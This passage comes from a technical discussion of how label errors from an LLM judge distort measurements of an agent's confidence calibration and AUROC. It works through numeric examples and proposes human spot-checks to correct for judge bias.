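When a model produces the labels, the evaluator measures how well the agent's confidence predicts that model's verdicts. Whether it also predicts correctness depends on the mistakes the labeling model makes. Let p be the share of steps that are correct, a the share of correct steps the labeler accepts, and b the share of wrong steps it accepts. The share of steps labeled correct is

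a·p + b·(1 − p)

Suppose 60 percent of an agent's steps are correct and its mean confidence is 0.75, so the signed gap is +0.15. A lenient judge accepts 95 percent of the correct steps and 40 percent of the wrong ones, so it labels 73 percent of the steps correct. Measured against the judge's labels, the gap shrinks to +0.02 and the agent looks calibrated.

If the labeler's mistakes have nothing to do with the agent's confidence, they also pull AUROC toward 0.5, by an amount that the evaluator can calculate. Let u be the share of steps labeled correct that are correct, and v the share of steps labeled wrong that are wrong. Then

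measured AUROC − 0.5 = (u + v − 1) · (true AUROC − 0.5)

In the ten-step example above, u is 0.94 and v is 0.476, which gives the 0.71.

But a labeler and an agent often make the same mistakes. If the booking agent misreads a date and gives its search a confidence of 0.9, a judge built on the same model may misread the date too and accept the search. The squared error is then 0.01, instead of the 0.81 it would be if the judge rejected the search. If the judge shared all of the agent's misconceptions, the agent could look perfectly calibrated while its confidence measured only how likely the judge was to accept its actions.

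Agreement between two models can't rule this out, since the models may share their mistakes. The two GPT-6 judges of coding runs almost always agreed with each other, but often disagreed with older judges. The two models that agreed on 91 percent of the answers in Annotrace may also share mistakes.

The choice of labels may change which method looks best. Liu and colleagues took most of their step labels from GPT-4o, which had access to the correct answer. Against those labels, GIBS usually performed best. On PRM800K, which has human labels, it had an AUROC of 0.656, while one of the simpler versions reached 0.818. The PRM800K solutions also lacked the explicit structure GIBS was designed to use, so the labels may not explain the different result.

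People can check the labeler on a small random sample. If two people each spend 30 minutes on every run, 50 runs of 40 steps take 50 hours and give 2,000 labeled steps. Labels from the same run tend to be similar, so they give less information than independent labels. If the average correlation between two labels in a run is 0.1, the 2,000 labels are equivalent to about 2,000 / (1 + 39 × 0.1), or 408, independent labels. That is enough to estimate the share of correct steps to within about five percentage points.

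If the judge's acceptance rate on these steps is 13 percentage points higher than people's, the evaluator can subtract 13 points from its rate on the other 450 runs. The evaluator should also compare the judge's error rates on steps where the agent was confident and steps where it was not. If the judge accepts 60 percent of the wrong steps the agent was confident about but only 20 percent of those it doubted, the scoring will favor confidence even when the agent is wrong.
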